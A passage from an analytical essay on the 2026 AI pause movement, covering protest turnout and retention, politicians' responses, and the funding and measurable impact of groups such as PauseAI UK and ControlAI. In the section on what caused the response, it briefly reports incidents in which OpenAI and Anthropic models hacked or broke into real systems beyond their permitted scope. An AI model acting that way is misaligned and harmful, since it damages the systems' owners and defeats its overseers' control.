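The share is therefore between about 0.2% and 5%. The top figure is too high, because some of the marchers had certainly been involved before September. A low share is normal. PauseAI lists more than 2,000 members in its online community and more than 100 volunteers, a ratio of about 5%, and joining that community takes more effort than filling in a form. Many people who signed up must also live too far from London to march, and some may have written to an MP instead.

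PauseAI UK could replace most of this guesswork by counting how many new sign-ups stay involved. Retention matters because 200 people who join a local group would help the movement more than 1,000 marchers who never return. None of the groups appears to have published retention figures for the autumn, but anyone with a sign-up list and an attendance list can produce them. The most useful figures would cover everyone who signed up between 8 and 30 September, and show what share joined a welcome call, what share came to one event and what share came to a second.

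### Established groups and new ones

If the Englers are right, groups built before September should have gained more than groups that started around then. PauseAI UK fits this prediction. Miller and one other person held its first protest in 2023, and by November 2026 it could fill part of Whitehall on its own. It had a name that newcomers could search for and people to run a march.

Stop the AI Race fits this pattern less well. It had been marching on laboratories since March, yet Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, counted about two dozen people at its rally nine days after Coxon's posts, no more than the 25 to 40 who used to attend AI protests in the city. The rally was on a Thursday morning, when most people are at work, and the group may have had little time to prepare. But other established groups had no more time, so existing before the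 surge of attention is evidently not enough to benefit from it. Stop the AI Race mainly organises marches on company offices, whereas PauseAI UK also has local groups to draw on.

Irreplaceable launched in August and was running a walkout in 50 places by October, which seems to contradict the theory. The group was new, but the climate, civil rights and union leaders whom KQED lists among its founders could call on people they already knew. If every site had drawn as many people as OpenAI's office did, about 1,200 would have taken part nationwide, slightly more than the highest estimate for PauseAI's march. The United States has about five times as many people as Britain, but the walkout was on a working day.

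Pull the Plug also relied on older networks. Camilla Royle reports in the newspaper Socialist Worker that 35 people came to the December march by coach from north Devon, where they are fighting a planned data centre. One campaigner says hundreds of people have attended public meetings about it. The Devon campaigners had a local group, a reason to stay together and somewhere to go next, and would probably have had all of these without Coxon. Pull the Plug's *Let People Control AI* also offered a placard-making evening three days before the march, buses on the day and an assembly afterwards. Newcomers therefore had several chances to meet the same people again, as the students in the Hong Kong experiment did.

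These cases suggest that a new organisation can use a surge of attention if it brings existing groups with it. This claim is weaker than the Englers' and rests on a few events that differed in country, weekday and demand. It also gives PauseAI a reason to work with local data-centre campaigns, although many of their members may want only to stop a particular data centre from being built.

### How politicians responded

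Members of Congress reacted to Coxon within about 48 hours. The Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". Bernie Sanders, an independent senator who sits with the Democrats, was working to introduce legislation to pause AI development, Lichtenberg reports. This is the closest response in Washington to what PauseAI wants, but Sanders is one of the Senate's most left-wing members, and his bill is unlikely to pass without Republican support.

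Another bill had better prospects. On 10 September, people with knowledge of the talks told the news site Semafor that Cruz was working on a bipartisan AI safety bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and John Thune, the Republican Senate majority leader. They said Coxon's resignation was a large part of the motive, according to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026). These sources are anonymous and spoke two days after the resignation, when linking a bill to it was an easy way to get attention.

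By mid-October the Trump administration was acting too. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that a federal body called the Super Intelligence Force held its first meeting. The body commissioned a study of AI risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, and asked an official, Emil Michael, to set up an incident-reporting system.

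The British government changed its tone more visibly. In January a minister had dismissed a call in the House of Lords for an international moratorium on superintelligence, arguing that Britain's best protection was to lead the world in developing and deploying AI (Hersey (2026), in *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push*). Soon after Coxon resigned, a former Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed banning the development of "out-of-control" models. On 15 September Louise Haigh, the prime minister's deputy, said the government needed to "heed the warnings" of people at the forefront of the technology.

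On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told Parliament that the world was at a "tipping point". In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would seek an international "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks. The government had previously dismissed an international moratorium, and was now proposing an international agreement. But the agreement would not stop anyone from training a larger model, and AI companies could support most of it without changing their plans. The proposal could also shrink the movement if people who marched in November conclude that the government is now dealing with the problem.

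### What caused the response

Campaigners, company insiders and break-ins by AI systems to other people's computers all put pressure on politicians in the same few months, but the order of events rules out some explanations for what politicians did. Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, after OpenAI admitted that its models had hacked a major repository of computer code. Coxon resigned nearly seven weeks later, so a security incident was enough to produce a bill without a surge of public attention. Lieu later used Coxon's warning to press for the bill, according to Sumsub's *US Lawmakers Urge AI Safeguards After Researcher's Warning* (2026). Cruz's remark and the reported Senate talks also came before any of the autumn protests, so the protests can't have caused them.

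The effects of insiders' warnings and security incidents are harder to separate. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models had broken into real systems during tests (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, September 2026). Coxon's posts appeared at the end of that period. Foot attributes the rush of sign-ups to both the stories about hacking and the warnings about extinction. If Coxon had resigned in a quiet month, he might have had only a million views, as Sharma did.

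Burnham's statement has the same problem, because it came nine days after PauseAI marched to his door but also within days of a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions. Burnham told Parliament that the attackers had used AI tools, according to Digital Journal's *World at AI 'tipping point', UK PM warns* (2026). Haigh credited the people developing the technology, not the protesters outside Downing Street that week. Meyer found in his work on the nuclear freeze that officials seldom admit protesters influenced them, so these statements don't prove that the marches had no effect. But they fit the simpler explanation that ministers were responding to an attack on their own department and to experts they couldn't easily dismiss.

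Election money may also have mattered. Hashim and Irwin report that Leading the Future, the industry-funded network, received no new donations in the quarter before the midterms, while committees backing AI safety became a major source of funds. A candidate who spoke up for safety in October might have been thinking of donors, voters, Coxon or all three.

The strongest case for organised pressure rests on work done before September. ControlAI had briefed more than 100 members of Congress and staff since mid-2025. A senator whose staff already understood the argument could respond to Coxon within hours, without first checking whether anyone serious agreed with him. This is plausible, but lawmakers who accept a briefing are probably already more sympathetic, so they might have spoken out sooner than others even without one.

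ControlAI could use its own diary to test whether briefing lawmakers makes them more likely to speak publicly about Coxon's warning. By 8 September, some lawmakers had met its staff, while others had agreed to a meeting but not yet had it. Both groups were willing to listen and differed mainly in the date of their appointment. If those already briefed were much more likely to speak publicly about the warning in the following week, the briefings probably helped. PauseAI could test constituents' letters in the same way, by comparing MPs who received their first letter in August with those who received it in October.

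## Raising money and judging what it bought

Public attention surged in September 2026, three months after da Rui and Fournes told donors that PauseAI's funds would last until October. They also said that it had operated on less than $600,000 since 2023 while building groups in more than 15 countries. That is under $200,000 a year, roughly what two or three experienced professionals might earn.

### What donors pay for and what volunteers give

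At first, volunteers did nearly all the work. PauseAI then hired two contractors, who helped run its first organisers' conference in London in June 2025. Later that year, it advertised four paid jobs after the Future of Life Institute gave it a grant. By mid-2026 it had an executive team and several country organisers. Besides staff, its main costs were conferences, software such as Activoice, and small grants.

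Some of the grants are very small. PauseAI has given more than €40,000 in "microgrants" for volunteers' projects. It also offers stipends of €175 a month, and appealed for €21,000 to support ten volunteers through 2026. At ten hours a week, that is about €4 an hour, so nobody is likely to volunteer for the money.

PauseAI also gets up to $10,000 a month in free advertising from Google. The full amount would be worth $120,000 a year, more than half of what PauseAI has spent in an average year. But PauseAI can't use it to pay salaries, and may not use all of it.

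Volunteers' time is worth more than any of these grants. If PauseAI's hundred or so volunteers each gave three hours a week, they would do the work of about eight full-time employees. Fournes worked full time without pay for two years, and Joseph Miller volunteered for two and a half years before PauseAI UK paid him. The $600,000 therefore understates the resources that went into the work. A donor who doubles the budget should not expect double the results, because new staff will want salaries from the first day.

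### The October deadline

Da Rui and Fournes offered donors three plans:

| Income per year | Staff | Activities |
|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | The existing executive team | Two organisers' conferences a year at their present size |
| About $1 million | Adds directors of operations, policy and fundraising, and two regional organisers | Larger conferences, money to start chapters, expansion into Asia |
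| About $3.5 million | Five regional organisers, public affairs staff in places such as the UK and EU, a content team and a chief of staff | First paid campaigns, and about ten times as much money for chapters |

The cheapest plan, called "survival", costs at least 50% more than PauseAI's average year so far. Hiring professional staff made PauseAI more capable but also easier to bankrupt, because employees have to be paid every month, while a volunteer network can go quiet for a few months and recover.

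PauseAI's chapters were still active after October. Boero (2026), in *Une marche pour arrêter la course à l'IA va traverser Paris*, reports that the French chapter called a march for 14 November, from the American embassy to the Chinese one, to demand a treaty. A week later PauseAI held its largest London rally so far. Neither event shows that the central team found the money it needed, because the French chapter pays its own staff and the British chapter has had to raise its own funds since the summer. A shortage of central funds would probably affect welcome calls, training and grants to new chapters first.

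On 25 November Gates still considered grassroots groups very underfunded compared with the rest of AI safety, and thought new money would be useful within weeks. Gates also warned that groups short of money can become too cautious to take opportunities. As the founder of Humans in Control, Gates is sympathetic to such groups, but the warning fits what happened in the autumn, because a group that may close in October is unlikely to hire someone in September to phone thousands of new supporters.

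### Chapters that pay their own way

PauseAI's French chapter, the first to support itself, can pay staff and run its own campaigns. In one campaign, which got national press coverage, it asked candidates in France's municipal elections to make pledges on AI safety.

Fees from the chapter's hundred or so paying members probably cover only part of the cost. If 100 members each paid €20 a month, the chapter would receive €24,000 a year, barely enough to employ one person full time on the French minimum wage. It must also have larger donors, or members who pay much more. Even so, having 100 people who pay every month is useful evidence of commitment, and their fees would still come in if a large donor left.

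PauseAI UK had to become independent more suddenly. It costs about £100,000 a year to run, and PauseAI's central team paid for all of it until the middle of 2026. In an appeal that year, PauseAI UK reported that it had raised £13,000 from individuals in two months and had enough money left for about three months of minimal spending. At that rate it would raise £78,000 in a year, although a new appeal often raises the most at the start, when loyal supporters hear about it.

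The September surge gave PauseAI UK many more people to ask for donations. To cover its costs, the chapter would need 1,667 people giving £5 a month, or about 8% of 20,000 sign-ups. Even on the most generous assumptions, a smaller share than that marched in November, so small donors alone probably can't support the chapter yet. Expecting chapters to support themselves would also favour rich countries. If PauseAI wants groups in Asia, someone elsewhere will probably have to pay for the first few years.

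### The larger budgets around it

PauseAI US planned to spend between $291,500 and $299,000 in 2025, nearly 90% of it on salaries. The Future of Life Institute spent $46.2 million that year, according to its *Finances* page. Curi (2026) reports in *AI safety money floods into political races* that AI safety groups and individual donors spent $48 million on American races in the 2026 cycle. Hashim and Irwin put spending by Leading the Future, the industry-funded network, at $28.4 million by mid-October.

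| Organisation or group | Period | Amount | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | 2023 to mid-2026 | Under $600,000 | Total budget |
| PauseAI US | 2025 | About $295,000 | Planned spending |
| ControlAI | Each year | $50 million | What it says it needs for a 10% chance of a ban |
| Future of Life Institute | 2025 | $46.2 million | Spending, including $26.7 million in grants |
| AI safety election donors | 2026 cycle, to mid-October | $48 million | Spending |
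| Leading the Future | To mid-October 2026 | $28.4 million | Spending |

The Future of Life Institute spent $5.8 million on media and outreach in 2025, nearly ten times PauseAI's three-year budget. Safety donors also outspent Leading the Future, so a general shortage of donors who worry about AI can't explain PauseAI's small budget. These donors mostly prefer funding candidates, research and established institutions to funding local organisers.

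Leading the Future accounts for only part of the industry's political spending, since AI companies also pay their own lobbyists. It launched with more than $100 million and had spent $28.4 million by October, so it is unclear why it had only a little over $20 million left. Some of the launch money may have been promised but never paid. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, cancelled a planned second donation of $25 million, partly because OpenAI's staff objected. That donation would have been more than 40 times what PauseAI had spent in its entire history.

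### Depending on a few donors

The Future of Life Institute has received more than 1,800 donations, but its largest donor by far is the programmer Vitalik Buterin, who made a fortune from cryptocurrency. The institute raised little new money in 2025 and spent from reserves that his 2021 gift helped to create. It says that Buterin has no role in its decisions, but his gift made it easier for the institute to help PauseAI hire its first substantial staff. If the institute's five directors changed their priorities, organisers in several countries could lose their jobs.

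Much of the other money available comes from people who got rich from AI. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that a further $40 billion a year for Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, depended on two AI companies selling shares to the public. Anthropic has since done so. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, raises the concern that safety funders would have much less to give if AI companies lost most of their value. One person Chen consulted thought this might not matter, because safety money would be less useful if AI had stalled.

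This reply overlooks that shares in AI companies would fall if a pause became likely, because investors would expect lower profits. Donors who held those shares would then have the least to give when the campaign was closest to winning. They would also have a financial interest in the movement failing, though some may sincerely want it to succeed. A movement that depends on these donors should build up cash reserves.

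### Taking money from AI company staff

Groups have different rules about money from the AI industry. The Future of Life Institute refuses donations from large technology companies and from any company trying to build artificial general intelligence. Humans in Control takes money from employees of frontier AI companies but not from their founders or most senior executives. PauseAI UK also accepts donations from employees, because Miller thinks some jobs at AI companies may help the cause and that a donor with good motives should be free to give.

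PauseAI UK asks anyone giving more than £10,000 where the money came from, whether they are acting for someone else and whether they have major financial interests in AI. Job titles are a cruder way to identify a conflict of interest, because an early Anthropic engineer may own more shares than a senior executive at a smaller company. A donor with shares in OpenAI might want protests aimed at Anthropic, and an investor who had bet on AI shares falling might want bigger protests. PauseAI UK's board has to approve large gifts, and the group promises to return the money if the donor tries to influence its strategy.

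The public may never learn who these donors are. PauseAI UK says that much of the money available to it is offered only if the donor stays publicly anonymous. Some donors have good reasons to ask for this, such as an AI company employee who fears retaliation, but a legislator then has to trust the board. The board's four members are all long-standing PauseAI members, and one of them, Miller, runs the group and needs money to pay its staff. PauseAI UK could let outsiders judge some of the risk without naming anyone by publishing the percentage of its income that comes from its largest donor and the percentage that comes from people who own stock in AI companies.

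### Can a funded campaign be grassroots?

Critics call a campaign "astroturf" if someone with money has manufactured what looks like spontaneous public support. Leicht's warning that officials discount opinion they can trace to safety funders is a version of this charge. The charge is likely to become more common, since Curi reports that allies of President Trump have begun a new line of attack on Anthropic and safety advocates associated with effective altruism.

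A movement can pay its organisers and still be genuine. Trade unions have always paid theirs, but with their members' money, so members can object if they dislike what the organisers do. PauseAI's volunteers have less control when the money comes from a foundation in another country.

A useful test of a campaign is whether it would continue if its main donor left. PauseAI did well in its early years, when volunteers campaigned with hardly any money, and directors of its Australian chapter expect to continue whatever happens to the central team. A campaign that pays for advertisements, collects names and sends letters on people's behalf would do badly, because the letters would stop when the money did. But a group can pass this test and still exaggerate its size. If a donor pays for the buses and placards, a legislator can't easily tell how many people would have come without them.

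The charge also applies to the other side, since Leading the Future's money came from a few investors and executives. But Leading the Future does not claim to be a popular movement, and politicians expect an industry to spend money on its own interests. A movement has more to lose from hidden funding because it asks politicians to believe that ordinary people support it.

### What charity law allows

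Political work is harder to fund than research, partly because of tax law. A US 501(c)(3) can't support or oppose candidates. Under the rules with the clearest limits, it can spend up to 20% of its first $500,000 on lobbying, and no more than a quarter of that on urging the public to contact legislators. A group with PauseAI US's budget could spend about $59,000 on lobbying, including less than $15,000 on appeals to the public. Volunteers' unpaid time doesn't count towards the limit, so the law constrains groups that rely on them much less.

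Humans in Control uses its 501(c)(3) for public education, volunteer training and chapters, and its 501(c)(4) for work aimed at candidates. Donors can't deduct gifts to the 501(c)(4) from their taxable income. PauseAI UK has not registered as a charity because it does political work.

These restrictions affect who gives. In *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election*, the group's founder recalls leaving a previous job thanks to gifts of about $400 to $10,000 from people who didn't need a tax deduction. The founder adds that many of the usual charitable funders exclude political organisations.

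### Activity, response and policy change

A donor can judge a campaign by what it does, such as holding meetings and sending letters; by what others do in response, such as signing a statement or reporting on a march; or by whether a government or company changes a rule or practice. Campaigns find their own activity easiest to report because they control it, but it is the weakest evidence of success.

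Leading the Future's own spending shows how misleading a response can be. Hashim and Irwin report that it spent $8.2 million opposing Alex Bores, a New York congressional candidate. Bores lost, so the money may have achieved its immediate aim. But the winner, Micah Lasher, later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies, which is roughly what Leading the Future wanted to prevent.

Dividing a budget by a count of activities can mislead in other ways. At its 2025 rate, PauseAI US would spend about $590,000 in two years. If it held its 194 meetings with lawmakers over that period, the budget comes to about $3,000 per meeting. Dividing the same money by its 5,000 calls and emails gives $118 each, and dividing it by the more than 50 local groups it says it has founded gives under $12,000 per group.

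These three figures can't all be right, because each one charges the whole budget to a single activity. Using them to judge PauseAI US would also encourage the wrong behaviour. It could halve its cost per meeting by visiting only the offices that most readily agree to meet, and it could found more groups by spending less time supporting existing ones. If only 20 of the 50 groups still met, the cost per active group would be nearly $30,000.

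Even an accurate cost per policy change would not show whether the change would have happened anyway. Miller described a scenario in which an AI disaster brings a million people to a PauseAI march in Westminster and the prime minister opens talks on a pause. A commenter put the chance of this at 0.5%, by multiplying a 50% chance that protests keep doubling in size, a 10% chance of a suitable disaster and a 10% chance that the government responds. Miller objected that a government is much more likely to respond after a disaster, and put the chance of a disaster at 30%. If the chance of a government response were 50% and the commenter's figure for protest growth stayed the same, the result would be 7.5%, or 15 times as high.

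The commenter also asked how large such a march would be if PauseAI did not exist. Miller replied that a donor should instead ask how much larger a donation would make the march, because PauseAI would continue in some form without the money. London has held the largest AI protests of any city since 2023, which Miller offers as some evidence that PauseAI UK makes a difference. But he admits there are many other possible explanations, and London is also home to Google DeepMind and hundreds of AI safety researchers.

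### The letter to Google DeepMind

For example, one of PauseAI UK's best-known results is an open letter it published in August 2025 to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. It accused the company of breaking the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises that AI companies made in 2024. More than 60 British politicians signed the letter.

Time magazine broke the news that Google DeepMind had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without first giving access to the UK's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. A couple of months after the letter, Google gave the institute early access to its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro. PauseAI UK calls this notable but does not say outright that the letter caused it.

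The activity and the response are easy to confirm because the letter, its signatures and the article are public. Several of the MPs who signed also spoke in the December debate on AI safety that PauseAI UK helped to organise, so the letter probably led to useful relationships. But PauseAI UK may not deserve credit for every signature, because ControlAI had already won over some British parliamentarians, who may have needed little persuasion to sign.

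Google also changed its behaviour, but only from one model to the next. PauseAI UK does not claim that the letter led to a law requiring early access, so Google remained free to refuse it for later models.

The timing supports the idea that the letter helped. The request was specific, Google could comply easily, and a second refusal would have given journalists an easy story. But the institute had its own reasons to ask for access, and a more capable model gave Google more reason to want outside testing. Google might also have planned to provide access before the letter. If Google had given the institute early access to older models, Gemini 2.5 Pro may have been an exception, and Google may have returned to its usual practice regardless of the letter.

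Rough probabilities can show how much credit it is reasonable to give the letter. Suppose the letter raised the chance of Google giving early access from 60% to 75%. Since Google did give access, the chance that the letter made the difference is the 15-point increase divided by 75, or 20%. This assumes that the letter could only have helped.

| Chance of access without the letter | Chance with it | Increase | Chance that the letter made the difference |
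|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60% | 30 points | 50% |
| 60% | 75% | 15 points | 20% |
| 85% | 90% | 5 points | 6% |

The cost per extra model tested early depends on the same guess about how much the letter raised the chance of early testing. If PauseAI UK spent £25,000 on the letter, a quarter of its present annual budget, crediting the letter with the whole result would give a cost of £25,000 for one model tested early. If the letter raised the chance by 15 percentage points, the cost is £25,000 divided by 0.15, or about £167,000. If it raised the chance by 5 points, the cost is £500,000.

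Better evidence could narrow the range. Emails between Google and the institute might show whether Google had agreed before August to provide access. An investigator could also check whether other AI companies, which received no such letter, gave the institute more access during the same months. If they did, a common cause such as government pressure would be more likely.

Whether early access is worth £167,000 depends on what happens after the tests. The institute can warn a company that a model is dangerous, but it has no legal power to stop its release.
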